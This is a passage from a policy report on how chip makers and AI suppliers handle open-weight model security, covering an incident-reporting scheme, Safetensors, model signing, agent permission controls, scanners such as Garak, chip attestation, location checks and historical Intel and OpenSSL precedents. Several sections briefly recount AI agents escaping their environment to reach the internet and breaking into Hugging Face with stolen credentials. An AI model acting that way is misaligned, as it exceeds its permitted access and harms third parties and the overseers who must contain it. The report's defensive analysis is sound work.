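SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests, rules for detecting attacks and recommended settings that other organisations could use directly. AI developers, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure could take part, and the same process would apply to open and closed models. Its governance is meant to be independent, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could observe but would have no control.

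Two of the deadlines match existing law. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours to report a personal data breach to a regulator, and American securities rules give listed companies four business days to disclose a cyber incident once they judge it material. Regulators can fine companies that miss those deadlines. SAFE would have no comparable power, and its drafters say they want it to focus on learning instead of blame or enforcement.

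The scheme also gives companies little legal reason to report incidents. Axios points out that the draft has no safe harbour, a promise that a company's report will not be used against it. A company that reported a break-in by its own AI agent could give evidence to the victim's lawyers, while most of the benefit would go to competitors that avoided the same mistake. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Their willingness is encouraging, but they had not yet had to report anything.

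SAFE's drafters modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers send NASA confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before publishing the lessons. NASA is independent of the aviation regulator, which generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A separate government agency with legal powers to investigate handles serious accidents. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared an agent's harness to a flight recorder, since it records everything the agent does, but in aviation mainly the accident investigators use the recorders. SAFE would both collect confidential reports and investigate serious incidents, but without the penalty waiver or the legal powers that support this work in aviation.

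### What SAFE might have changed in July

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If SAFE had existed and its deadlines had run from that day, OpenAI would have had to report confidentially by 24 July and publicly by 19 August. It told the public on 21 July, so those two deadlines would probably have made little difference.

A near-miss report might have helped more. One of OpenAI's agents first got requests out to the internet on 26 May, 45 days before the break-in began. If that counted as a near miss, reporting it to outside experts could have led someone to recognise the danger before July. But OpenAI's staff failed to see what the early signs meant, so they could not have reported the danger. OpenAI was also not a member of the alliance, so the scheme would not have applied to it.

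SAFE could protect third parties in cases like this because members must warn organisations their agents harm. The scheme works best when the operator is honest and the harm is accidental, and it would do much less about deliberate misuse. Someone who uses a downloaded model to attack a hospital will not file the report due within four business days. The hospital could file one, but the prompts and the record of the agent's actions would be on the attacker's computer.

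SAFE still appears to be a draft. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a current request for comments, and there is no public sign that the exchange has started accepting reports. In August, Cybersecurity Dive questioned how much influence the guidelines would have without OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Safe files and signed models

The alliance's technical contributions are further along than SAFE. One of the most useful is Safetensors, a file format that protects people from a simple attack. Developers used to share many models in the pickle format, which can contain instructions as well as data. Opening a pickle file can run those instructions, so a malicious model can give an attacker control of the computer as soon as someone opens the file.

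A Safetensors file holds only data. It begins with the length of a header, which lists the shape and position of each block of weights. The weights make up the rest of the file. Loading the file copies numbers into memory and runs no code from it. The header must also account for every byte, so a loader that enforces this rule will reject a file with a program added at the end. The attacker in the November malware campaign hid a trojan at the end of files in another format.

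An attacker could still disguise a program as a block of weights, though the victim would need other software to extract and run it. Safetensors also cannot show whether the weights are trustworthy, because a model with a hidden backdoor can still be a valid Safetensors file.

Digital signatures reveal changes made after publication. In addition to models, Nvidia now signs agent skills, which are packaged instructions that teach an agent to do a task. Nvidia scans each skill for hidden commands, signs it and adds a card describing what the skill does.

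Someone who removes a model's safeguards can also sign the modified model. The main benefit of signing for third parties is indirect, since it leaves attackers with fewer hijacked computers to use against them.

Both measures are older than the alliance. Hugging Face introduced Safetensors in 2022, and *NVIDIA Introduces Model Signing for Enhanced AI Security* (Pinkston, 2025) described Nvidia's signing of models a year before the alliance launched. Suppliers and hosting platforms evidently had enough reason of their own to develop these protections. The alliance can help spread their use, for example by persuading more publishers to sign their models.

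### Controls on what agents can reach

Much of the alliance's work concerns secure deployment, especially what an agent can do once it is running. Several members are working on identity. HPE (2026), for instance, describes using open-source identity systems to secure software development. The company contributes to SPIFFE, a standard for giving each program its own identity, and SPIRE, software that implements it. SPIRE checks what a program is and where it is running, then issues a certificate that usually expires within hours. A database can refuse any agent that lacks the right certificate.

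Short-lived certificates limit the damage from theft. The Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI's agent found in July would probably have been useless by then if they had expired soon after creation.

Identity alone does not determine what an agent may do. Amazon's Cedar is a language for writing permissions, so a hospital can specify that its scheduling agent may read the calendar but not patients' records. Nvidia's OpenShell runs an agent in an environment that limits what the agent can see and change. Red Hat has started a project called asago, which turns an organisation's written policies into limits on its agents and records how each limit follows from the policy.

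Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that NOOA, Nvidia's framework for building agents, represents an agent as a class, a standard unit of code in Python. The class sets out what the agent can do, what it remembers, which prompts it receives and what kind of answer each action must return. If a hospital changed the prompt for an agent that calculates drug doses, its engineers could run the same test cases before and after the change and compare the answers, as they would with any other program.

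NOOA makes mistakes easier to find before an agent reaches patients, if someone writes good tests. It does not itself block an agent's actions. Nvidia calls it a research preview, so companies may wait before relying on it.

These tools protect whoever installs them, including an organisation that has never run a model but expects attacks from agents. This makes the distinction between user security and third-party security slightly less clear. An organisation still needs staff who know about the tools and have time to set them up, and many small clinics and town councils have no such staff.

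Nvidia's announcements give few figures on how widely members use these tools or how well they work. One exception is Uber's system for monitoring agents, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. These figures show that the tool can run at scale, but they don't measure how many attacks it has stopped.

Some of the tools also work closely with Nvidia's products. Cisco's DefenseClaw, which controls what agents do, runs on top of Nvidia's OpenShell. Okta is building examples for agents that run in OpenShell, and CrowdStrike is adapting one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. Companies may choose Nvidia's software because it is good and free, but the neutrality argument would be stronger if the alliance showed that the same protections worked equally well with other companies' models and chips.

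### Tests for models and software

Garak, an open-source scanner from Nvidia, tests models before an organisation deploys them. It sends a model many hostile prompts, then checks the answers for private data, forbidden content or signs that the model followed a hidden instruction. Microsoft has contributed several tools for the same general purpose. One of them, RAMPART, turns a past incident into a test that runs whenever developers change their software, so the same fault does not return unnoticed.

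Other tools look for flaws in ordinary software. Microsoft's MDASH uses several AI agents to find possible bugs, debate them and show which ones an attacker could exploit. Capital One, Cloudflare and Visa have also released tools for finding flaws. IBM and Red Hat offer digitally signed patches for open-source software through their Lightwell project. This part of the alliance's work can also help people outside it. If MDASH finds a flaw in a widely used program and the maintainers fix it, every organisation that installs the patch benefits.

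But attackers can also use tools that find flaws. The attackers that the NCSC described in November were already using harnesses meant for security testing, though the agency did not link those attacks to the alliance's tools. Publishing a powerful bug-finding harness raises much the same question as publishing a model's weights, and the alliance has not proposed a test for when a harness is too dangerous to release.

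### How Nvidia checks its own models

The stated work of Nvidia's new safety team is to test agents and repair software. Neither Nvidia's *Senior Manager, AI Safety and Security Engineering*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, nor The Next Web's report on the team's four senior posts mentions any role for the team in deciding whether Nvidia should publish the weights of a model such as Nemotron.

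In its job advertisement, Nvidia praises "broad scientific scrutiny" of open models but relies on internal review to establish trust in the team's own results. A job advertisement is a poor guide to how a team will eventually work, and Nvidia could publish the results later. Until it does, outsiders cannot use the team's findings to judge Nvidia's releases.

Nvidia publishes much of Nemotron's training data, so researchers can check it for dangerous or poisoned material as well as test the finished model. The company also issues model cards, which describe each model's intended uses and limits. Since 2025 it has had a written policy for assessing risks from its most advanced models, but Nvidia wrote that policy, applies it and can change it.

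Disclosing how a model was trained does not show what happens when someone tries to misuse it. Nvidia could find out by testing the first Nemotron 4 model for misuse before releasing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If Nvidia published the results and the level of danger at which it would have withheld the model, outsiders could judge both the threshold and the release decision.

### What a change of licence might mean for safeguards

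Under Nvidia's earlier Open Model License, a user who disabled a model's guardrail without putting a similar one in place lost the right to use the model. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) released OpenMDW-1.1, a licence designed for AI models, and Nvidia said it would adopt it for future releases of Nemotron and three other model families.

The foundation calls OpenMDW a permissive alternative to licences with "restrictive usage limitations". Its announcement does not mention guardrails, which leaves open whether users of future Nemotron models will still have to keep them. Permissive licences usually do not require this. If OpenMDW-1.1 does not either, Nvidia will have dropped a term that protected third parties, at least for models it had previously released under the older licence.

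Losing the licence term on safeguards would make little difference to criminals, who ignore licences, but it could matter more for companies and hosting platforms that obey the law. The old term gave Nvidia a legal reason to ask a platform to remove a Nemotron model uploaded without its safeguards. Without the term, Nvidia would depend more on the platform's own rules. Nvidia could write those rules for Hugging Face if it bought the company. Huang has promised to support open models "from every model builder" but has not said which modified models the platform would refuse.

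There are also good reasons to drop such a term. A security team may need a model that does not refuse to read attack commands, as Hugging Face did in July, and a researcher may remove refusals to study them. Both would have to decide whether they had left a "similar" guardrail in place. A narrower term could forbid distributing a model for use in crime but still allow people to change it for research or defence.

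### The work set against the five tasks

Nvidia's launch announcement and its August list together name more than thirty tools, models and research projects. The table matches the main ones, along with SAFE and Akrites, to the five security tasks.

| Task | Supplier-led work | Who benefits most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Safetensors; signed models and agent skills | Users | Hidden flaws in a genuine model |
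| Secure deployment | SPIFFE and SPIRE, Cedar, OpenShell, asago, NOOA | Organisations that install the tools | Organisations without the staff to do so |
| Safeguards against misuse | Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails; Mistral's Shieldstral, a model that screens for unsafe content; Garak | Users, and third parties where the operator keeps the safeguards | Users who remove them |
| Decision to release | None | Nobody | Tests, thresholds and staged access |
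| Response to incidents | SAFE (draft), Akrites, Lightwell | Users and third parties | Deliberate misuse; companies outside the scheme |

Most of the suppliers' work concerns user security, as one would expect if they invest mainly in measures that increase sales. The main exceptions are incident response and the repair of shared software. These could protect many people with no connection to the suppliers, but SAFE has not begun and repairs help only those who install them.

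Factors other than the suppliers' commercial interest could also explain this pattern. Most of the alliance's members sell or maintain software, so they contribute what they already make. Engineers also know how to check a signature, whereas experts disagree about how to measure a model's danger. A group of security companies with no chip maker among them might well have started with the same projects.

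Neither announcement sets a condition for releasing a model. Two of the tools could help someone decide whether to release one. Garak can show how vulnerable a model is to hostile prompts, and the software company Cognition has published a test that measures security and alignment risks in models based on open ones. But neither tool sets a limit on acceptable risk. The clearest statement about a future release is SpaceXAI's plan to publish the weights of its Grok models, which Nvidia presents as a contribution to the alliance.

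This gap matters because users can remove safeguards after a model is released. Gene Moody, a technology executive at the security company Action1, made this point to Muncaster when the alliance launched. Even with better tools for running models safely, someone still has to decide whether to publish them.

The alliance could address release testing without deciding which models its members may publish. It could ask members to test each powerful model with its safeguards removed, publish the results and give security teams access before everyone else. Several members are developers who could start at once. Anyone can propose changes to SAFE in the alliance's public repository, so someone outside the industry could submit a draft on release testing. The response from Nvidia and the other members would be better evidence of their priorities than the lack of a draft so far.

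## What suppliers can do about misuse of their hardware

Once a model's weights are public, the machines that run the model are one of the few places left to stop misuse. A supplier's options there depend mostly on who controls the machine. A chip designer or server maker gives up control when it sells the hardware. After that, it can still update its software, inspect a site if the contract allows, and refuse to sell the customer any more. A cloud provider keeps the hardware in its own buildings and can disconnect a customer within minutes.

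### What a chip can prove

Attestation is cryptographic evidence from a device about its identity and the software it runs. Nvidia uses it in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-centre chips.

1. A program on the server collects measurements of the chip's firmware (its built-in software) and settings. A measurement is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
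2. The chip signs the measurements with a secret key, and a certificate on the chip ties that key to Nvidia.
3. The program sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail.

The checks run daily or on demand. They work on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware. It does not show who is using the chip or for what.

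Confidential computing uses attestation to hide a customer's work from the owner of the machine. Suppose a hospital rents a server to run a model on patients' records. The server's main processor sets aside an area of memory that the cloud provider's staff cannot read. The AI chip blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts the data that travels between it and the processor. Before sending any records, the hospital asks both devices for attestation, and it releases the key that unlocks the records only if both pass. A dishonest employee of the cloud provider would then see only encrypted data.

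This is excellent user security, but it protects every user. A cloud that cannot read a hospital's records cannot read a criminal's prompts either.

### Why a chip has no record of the model's purpose

When someone types a prompt, software on the server turns the words into numbers and sends the AI chip instructions, mostly to multiply large grids of numbers. The model's name and the readable text stay in that software. The chip does the same kind of arithmetic whether the model is summarising a discharge letter or writing a ransom note. Fleet Intelligence collects data on temperature, power, errors and how busy each chip is, none of which would show which of these tasks the model was doing.

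A supplier can sometimes recognise a distinctive calculation, as Nvidia did when it slowed cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. But a language model performs the same kind of calculation whether its use is harmful or harmless. Even the prompt may not show which it is, because a request to find a way into a hospital's network is legitimate if the hospital hired the person asking.

Engineers could extend attestation to the model. A program in the sealed area could take a fingerprint of the weights before loading them and add it to the signed report. A hospital could then prove to a regulator that it runs an approved model. The method would do little against someone who wants to hide which model they are running. Changing one weight in a trillion produces a new fingerprint, so a list of banned models would miss every modified copy. A chip that ran only approved models would block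 those copies, but it would also prevent researchers from running any model they had fine-tuned until it was approved.

### A trillion parameters in one server

The hardware needed to run a very large model is smaller than its parameter count suggests. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in four bits:

1,000,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 4,000,000,000,000 bits = 500 gigabytes

A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so the four-bit weights fit. Four-bit formats also store scaling factors, which typically add 6% to 12% to the weights' size. That leaves roughly 100 gigabytes of working memory for intermediate results as the model processes text. At sixteen bits per parameter, the same weights would take 2,000 gigabytes and need at least 25 chips. Rounding them to four bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, which an attacker may accept.

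The US rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies to large clusters. It is meant to stop companies from China and certain other countries renting American chips abroad to train advanced models. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides those companies with more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". Data centres that share work over a network count as one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

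A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, an 80-gigabyte chip from 2022, scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The table compares this with the chips needed to run and train some large models. The training figure comes from DeepSeek, which reported using 2,048 H800s for its V3 model in 2024. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China with about the same processing performance.

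| Task | 80-gigabyte chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Run a one-trillion-parameter model at four bits | 8 | 1% |
| Run a three-trillion-parameter model at four bits | 24 | 3% |
| Train DeepSeek V3 | 2,048 | 270% |

The threshold would cover a training run like DeepSeek's but almost no one who only wants to use the finished model. Large attacks need more than one server, but not many more. If each agent used 2 gigabytes of working memory, one server could hold about 50 agents. The roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would then have needed 14 servers, about 15% of the threshold.

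The rule's purpose is to limit training, so none of this makes it a bad rule. But a control on misuse would have to apply even to a single server, so it would cover every hospital and university that runs a large model on its own machines. In the same rule, the Bureau also abolished an export category for model weights. This did not loosen any restriction on open-weight models, because the category had applied only to unpublished weights.

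### What a cloud can check

Before renting out a machine, a cloud provider can verify a customer's identity document, means of payment and, if the customer is a company, its owners. It can also ask what the customer plans to use the machine for. Its terms of service can forbid attacks on other people's systems, which gives it a contractual right to close the account of anyone who makes them.

How much a cloud provider can see once a customer starts using its service depends on what it sells. If the provider runs the model itself and customers only send prompts, it can filter prompts and answers as a closed-model developer does. If it rents out a whole machine, it cannot read the prompts without going into the customer's files, and with confidential computing it cannot read them at all.

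A cloud provider can act on a complaint without knowing anything about the model. For example, a hospital under attack can usually find the network addresses the attack is coming from. If an address belongs to a cloud provider, the provider can match it to an account, preserve the records and disconnect the machine. This is the most direct way any compute supplier can protect third parties from a downloaded model.

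Suspending a customer's account is more likely to delay an attack than to end it. At 10 gigabits per second, the customer can copy 500 gigabytes of weights to a new provider in about seven minutes. To refuse the customer, the new provider would need to know about the suspension, and criminals can hide their identity by signing up with stolen identities or through a reseller.

Automatic monitoring can flag far more honest customers than criminals. Suppose a cloud has 100,000 customers, 20 of whom are criminals, and its system flags 16 of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. The system would flag about 1,016 accounts, 98% of them belonging to honest customers. Staff would have to investigate before closing accounts, and a new specialist cloud may have few people to do this.

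Governments have recently pushed cloud providers to learn more about their customers. For years the Commerce Department did not treat renting out computing capacity as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A company in China could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. A November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register also made certain chip exports to China conditional on customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

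Customer checks for export rules establish nationality and ownership, which are poor guides to criminal intent. A ransomware gang with a respectable-looking company in an allied country could pass them. But verifying customers takes much the same work whether the aim is to enforce export rules or prevent misuse, so a cloud that builds a good system for the first could also use it for the second at little extra cost.

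### How a location check works

American export controls forbid the sale of many advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around them by sending the chips through other countries. One proposed remedy is to make each chip show where it is.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip look farther away but cannot make it look nearer. The chip also has to sign its answer, or the smuggler could leave another computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

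Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not neighbouring warehouses. A smuggler can also evade the checks by leaving the chip disconnected. But if the buyer has agreed to report, a seller that shipped 1,000 chips and receives reports from only 900 has a reason to send an inspector.

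Location checks on chips matter less for the security of open-weight models than the political attention suggests, because someone attacking a hospital with a downloaded model can use chips that are where they should be. The dispute over these checks is more useful as evidence of how a chip designer behaves when legislators ask it to control its product.

### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster and other members of Congress proposed the Chip Security Act. As drafted, the bill would require a way to track advanced chips, such as inspections, company declarations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

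That summer China objected as well. Heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* reports that the country's cyberspace regulator accused Nvidia of equipping its products with tracking features and kill switches, which turn a chip off remotely. Nvidia answered both governments in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips had any such features and saying they never should.

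In December 2025 Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence. The company said the service was optional and that customers would install it themselves, and repeated that its chips had no hardware tracking. An Nvidia official said the software could estimate a chip's location from its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

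The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked for confirmation. Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in presenting it as feasible, but his account fits the product Nvidia was already offering.

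On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require specialist clouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service, but it gave no start date. The service then covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the total. Assuming revenue of $50,000 per chip, including networking, Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the latest quarter alone would correspond to about two million chips.

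Three days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), he had never acknowledged this before. Senator Warren accused him of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion. Huang denied lying and said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China.

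The hearing also covered Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Mollman reports Huang as saying that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's inspectors see some of the machines in its data centres. Huang still told the senators he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. The case shows that a chip designer may learn little from inspecting a customer, and cutting off supply does nothing about the chips the customer already has.

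Jensen Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had come to recognise that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He is probably right, since chips pass through manufacturers, distributors and cloud providers in many countries. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to misuse of open-weight models, because the attacker may have bought or rented the hardware legally.

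Congress may soon decide part of the matter by legislating on chip exports. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* on 4 December that committee chairman Tim Scott had approved adding three chip-export bills, which were not yet law, to the annual defence bill.

### The case against remote controls

Nvidia's security argument against kill switches is strong. Its chips are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems. A command that could turn off a criminal's chip could also turn off a hospital's, and anyone who stole the ability to send it could hold thousands of hospitals to ransom at once. If this vulnerability were in the hardware, a software update might not remove it.

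Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption device from 1993 that let officials obtain a key to decrypt messages. Nvidia presents it as proof that built-in access creates weaknesses attackers can exploit. But the chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze demonstrated in 1994, let users forge a 16-bit checksum and keep the encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their messages. This flaw is also a warning to supporters of chip controls, because the people they most want to control have the most reason to look for similar workarounds.

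The argument is much weaker against location checks, because a thief could not use a program that only reads a chip's status to switch the chip off. Nvidia drew this distinction in 2025, when it defended "optional software features, controlled by the user". Some cloud providers must now install Fleet Intelligence, but the software still cannot alter their machines.

Privacy is the better objection to monitoring. A company's competitors would be interested in records of where its chips are and how busy they are, and a hostile government could use those records to choose targets. Fleet Intelligence sends such data to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia publishes the source code of the program that customers install, so they can check what the program collects, but they cannot tell from the code what happens to the data once it reaches Nvidia. Customers outside the United States may also worry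 that American officials could demand the data.

Nvidia also had commercial reasons to oppose controls. Washington had agreed to let it sell the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, only in July 2025, after Huang lobbied for it personally, according to CPO Magazine. Chinese regulators then summoned the company over possible tracking in that chip. Nvidia published its August statement in English and Chinese, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* notes. By November 2026 its China business had shrunk, and the greater danger to the company was that Congress would restrict sales elsewhere. Nvidia's resistance in 2025 and its concession in 2026 both fit its commercial interest at the time. The danger of a kill switch is real whatever Nvidia's motives, but it would be unwise to expect the company, without outside pressure, to adopt controls that reduce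 its sales.

### Which tasks each supplier can affect

Cloud providers can do much more for third parties than companies that only sell hardware can. The table excludes what suppliers do as developers of their own models.

| Task | Chip designers | Server makers | Clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| File integrity | Some: tools for signing models | Little | A good deal: scan and verify the models they offer |
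| Secure deployment | A good deal: attestation, confidential computing, patches | Some: secure settings and firmware updates | A good deal: isolation, access controls, patches |
| Safeguards against misuse | Very little | Very little | A good deal when they run the model; little when they rent out the machine |
| Decision to release | None | None | None, though they can decline to host a model |
| Response to incidents | Some: repair their own products, refuse further sales | Some: repair their own products | A good deal: trace attacks, keep records, suspend accounts |

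A group that buys its own server is beyond the reach of any cloud.

Chip designers may be best able to limit misuse through their contracts with cloud providers. Nvidia has shown that it can require specialist clouds abroad to use Fleet Intelligence. While chips are scarce, it could also require clouds to verify customers, answer abuse reports promptly and tell one another about accounts they close for attacks. The measures it announced in November concern smuggling and export rules. Extending them to attacks on third parties would lose Nvidia some customer goodwill and perhaps some sales, so it is a fair test of whether the company will accept such losses to protect people who never buy its chips.

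## How chip makers have shaped software and its security

Chip makers have influenced other companies' software for decades, usually without setting conditions in sales contracts. They have paid for software, added security features to hardware, and given programmers free tools. Each method has improved products for people who never dealt with the chip maker, but the methods differ in how much control the chip maker gained and how easily anyone could object.

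### Intel and the products around its chips

In the 1990s Intel was in much the same position as Nvidia is now. It already made most PC processors, so it could grow only if people found more reasons to buy PCs. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) found that Intel believed it lacked the skills to make every complementary product itself and therefore had to encourage many other companies to make them.

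Those companies had good reason to hesitate. If a small firm spent $5 million developing video-calling software for PCs and the product sold well, Intel could release its own version for free and wipe out the firm's investment. Gawer and Henderson call this a "squeeze" and consider the fear of it rational. Intel could easily break a promise not to squeeze anyone, so it used its organisational structure and internal processes to make the promise more believable. For example, it gave much of its work on shared technologies to a laboratory that did not have to make a profit and so had less reason to compete with the firms Intel was trying to attract.

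Intel also led the groups that designed common connections for PCs, such as USB. The Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson describes its method in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003). The founding companies pooled some patents, published a standard and licensed it to any company that agreed not to charge them for its own conflicting patents. The public gained a great deal, because a USB mouse works just as well on a PC with an AMD processor. Anderson thought Intel also wanted common standards so that no competitor could control a technology that might threaten its dominance, as IBM's Micro Channel connection might have done.

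The Open Secure AI Alliance similarly depends on outside contributors. A security firm that contributes a tool may fear that Nvidia will copy it and give the copy away with its chips. Huang has made a similar promise to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder. That promise would be more believable if Hugging Face had its own board and Nvidia could not overrule that board's decisions about competitors' models.

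Intel supported Linux for similar reasons. It bought a stake in the Linux company Red Hat in 1998, and two years later it helped found a development laboratory that became part of the Linux Foundation. Many large servers at the time ran versions of Unix on other companies' processors, so each customer who moved to Linux was a potential customer for Intel.

By 2017 Intel's employees were writing about 13% of the changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was more than any other company contributed. Intel also runs a free service that tests any programmer's proposed changes and emails the programmer if something breaks. Linux users benefit from this work whichever processor they own. Intel influenced Linux but did not control it, because the kernel's maintainers could reject its code.

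### What Heartbleed changed

OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts connections between computers, had a flaw called Heartbleed that became public on 7 April 2014. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned the message along with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords or the server's secret key. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24% to 55% of popular websites using this kind of encryption were exposed.

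OpenSSL had no full-time developers at the time, no policy for handling vulnerabilities and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. It received about $2,000 a year in donations. This counts against the argument that a large supplier will pay for shared security because it gains enough to justify covering the whole cost itself. Intel made the processors in most of the world's servers, and few people would shop or bank online without encryption. Yet neither Intel nor any other large company that depended on OpenSSL had given it enough to pay one full-time programmer.

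The Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII) within three weeks of the disclosure of the Heartbleed bug. Its 17 corporate members included Intel, Dell, IBM, HP, Huawei and several cloud providers (Linux Foundation, 2014). According to eWeek, the CII asked each company for $100,000 a year for three years. Intel's revenue in 2014 was about $56 billion, or roughly $100,000 a minute. The CII had raised $5.4 million in total by the end of May (Internet News, *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million*, 2014).

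CII paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers, a security audit and the project's first face-to-face meeting, at which members drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy. Other donations paid for two more developers. Walden measured how the project changed afterward.

| Measure | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time developers | None | Four with outside funding |
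| Reported vulnerabilities | 66 in about 16 years | 110 in about five years |
| Changes to the code per month | Baseline | Three times as many by the end of 2016 |
| Complexity of the code | Hard to read and maintain | Significantly lower |

The rise in reported vulnerabilities was good news, because more people were looking for flaws and fixing them. Walden concludes that a short list of known vulnerabilities may only mean that nobody is looking. Buyers should read claims about open-weight models with the same caution, because a model with no known backdoor may be safe or may not have been tested thoroughly.

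To estimate the effect on the code, Walden compared trends in the 25 months before and after February 2015, when the large changes began. This method can show that the project changed abruptly, but it cannot separate the effect of CII's money from the effects of other donations, new volunteers and worldwide attention. The improvement is still strong evidence that a small amount of money can greatly help a neglected project.

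Each company that contributed to the Core Infrastructure Initiative had a seat on the steering committee, which chose the projects to fund. An advisory board that included the security expert Bruce Schneier suggested candidates. The sponsors could therefore decide which software received help, but OpenSSL's own members wrote its policies and code. Anyone who disliked the result could copy the code and develop their own version, as Google did with BoringSSL and the OpenBSD project did with LibreSSL.

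This is the best precedent for suppliers paying for security tools that other people control. It fits the software around open-weight models well, including file scanners and the programs that run models, because maintainers can repair such software after release. Walden cites research showing that the 100 most popular websites had repaired Heartbleed within 48 hours. The precedent fits the models themselves poorly, because nobody can send out a similar repair for a model that an attacker downloaded for its dangerous abilities.

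In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged CII into the new Open Source Security Foundation, which now runs CII's badge scheme for projects that follow good security practices. In 2022 Intel, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others pledged more than $30 million to a plan expected to cost about $150 million. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services. Neither Intel nor Nvidia was among these donors. Both companies may support the work in other ways, but two closed-model developers helped pay for security that chip makers also benefit from.

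### When Intel's earnings fell

Intel's revenue fell from $79 billion in 2021 to $53 billion in 2024, when it lost almost $19 billion. The company then planned to cut its core workforce to about 75,000 by the end of 2025, a quarter fewer than a year earlier, and its open-source work also suffered.

In July 2025 Intel shut down Clear Linux, its own version of the Linux operating system, and immediately stopped providing security updates. Users had to switch to another system or run software that nobody would repair. When Intel employees left the company, several Linux drivers (programs that let the operating system work with particular hardware) also lost their maintainers, including one that reads the temperature of Intel's own processors.

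That October, Kevork Kechichian, the head of Intel's data-centre business, said the company had to find a way to benefit from its open-source work without letting everyone else take advantage of it. His concern is understandable, since AMD could use much of what Intel had paid for. But that openness had also made Intel's contributions very valuable to the public.

Intel remained one of the Linux kernel's largest contributors, because few companies would buy server processors that Linux did not support well. This is what one would expect of a supplier that pays for work when the extra sales exceed the cost. When money is short, such a supplier first cuts projects with a weak connection to sales, however many people use them.

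Nvidia's executives have had no reason to choose between security work and jobs, because the company's profits have grown so quickly that the work costs very little by comparison. A hospital that relies on a free security tool from Nvidia should therefore want to know who would maintain the tool if Nvidia stopped.

### A security chip and the question of whom it serves

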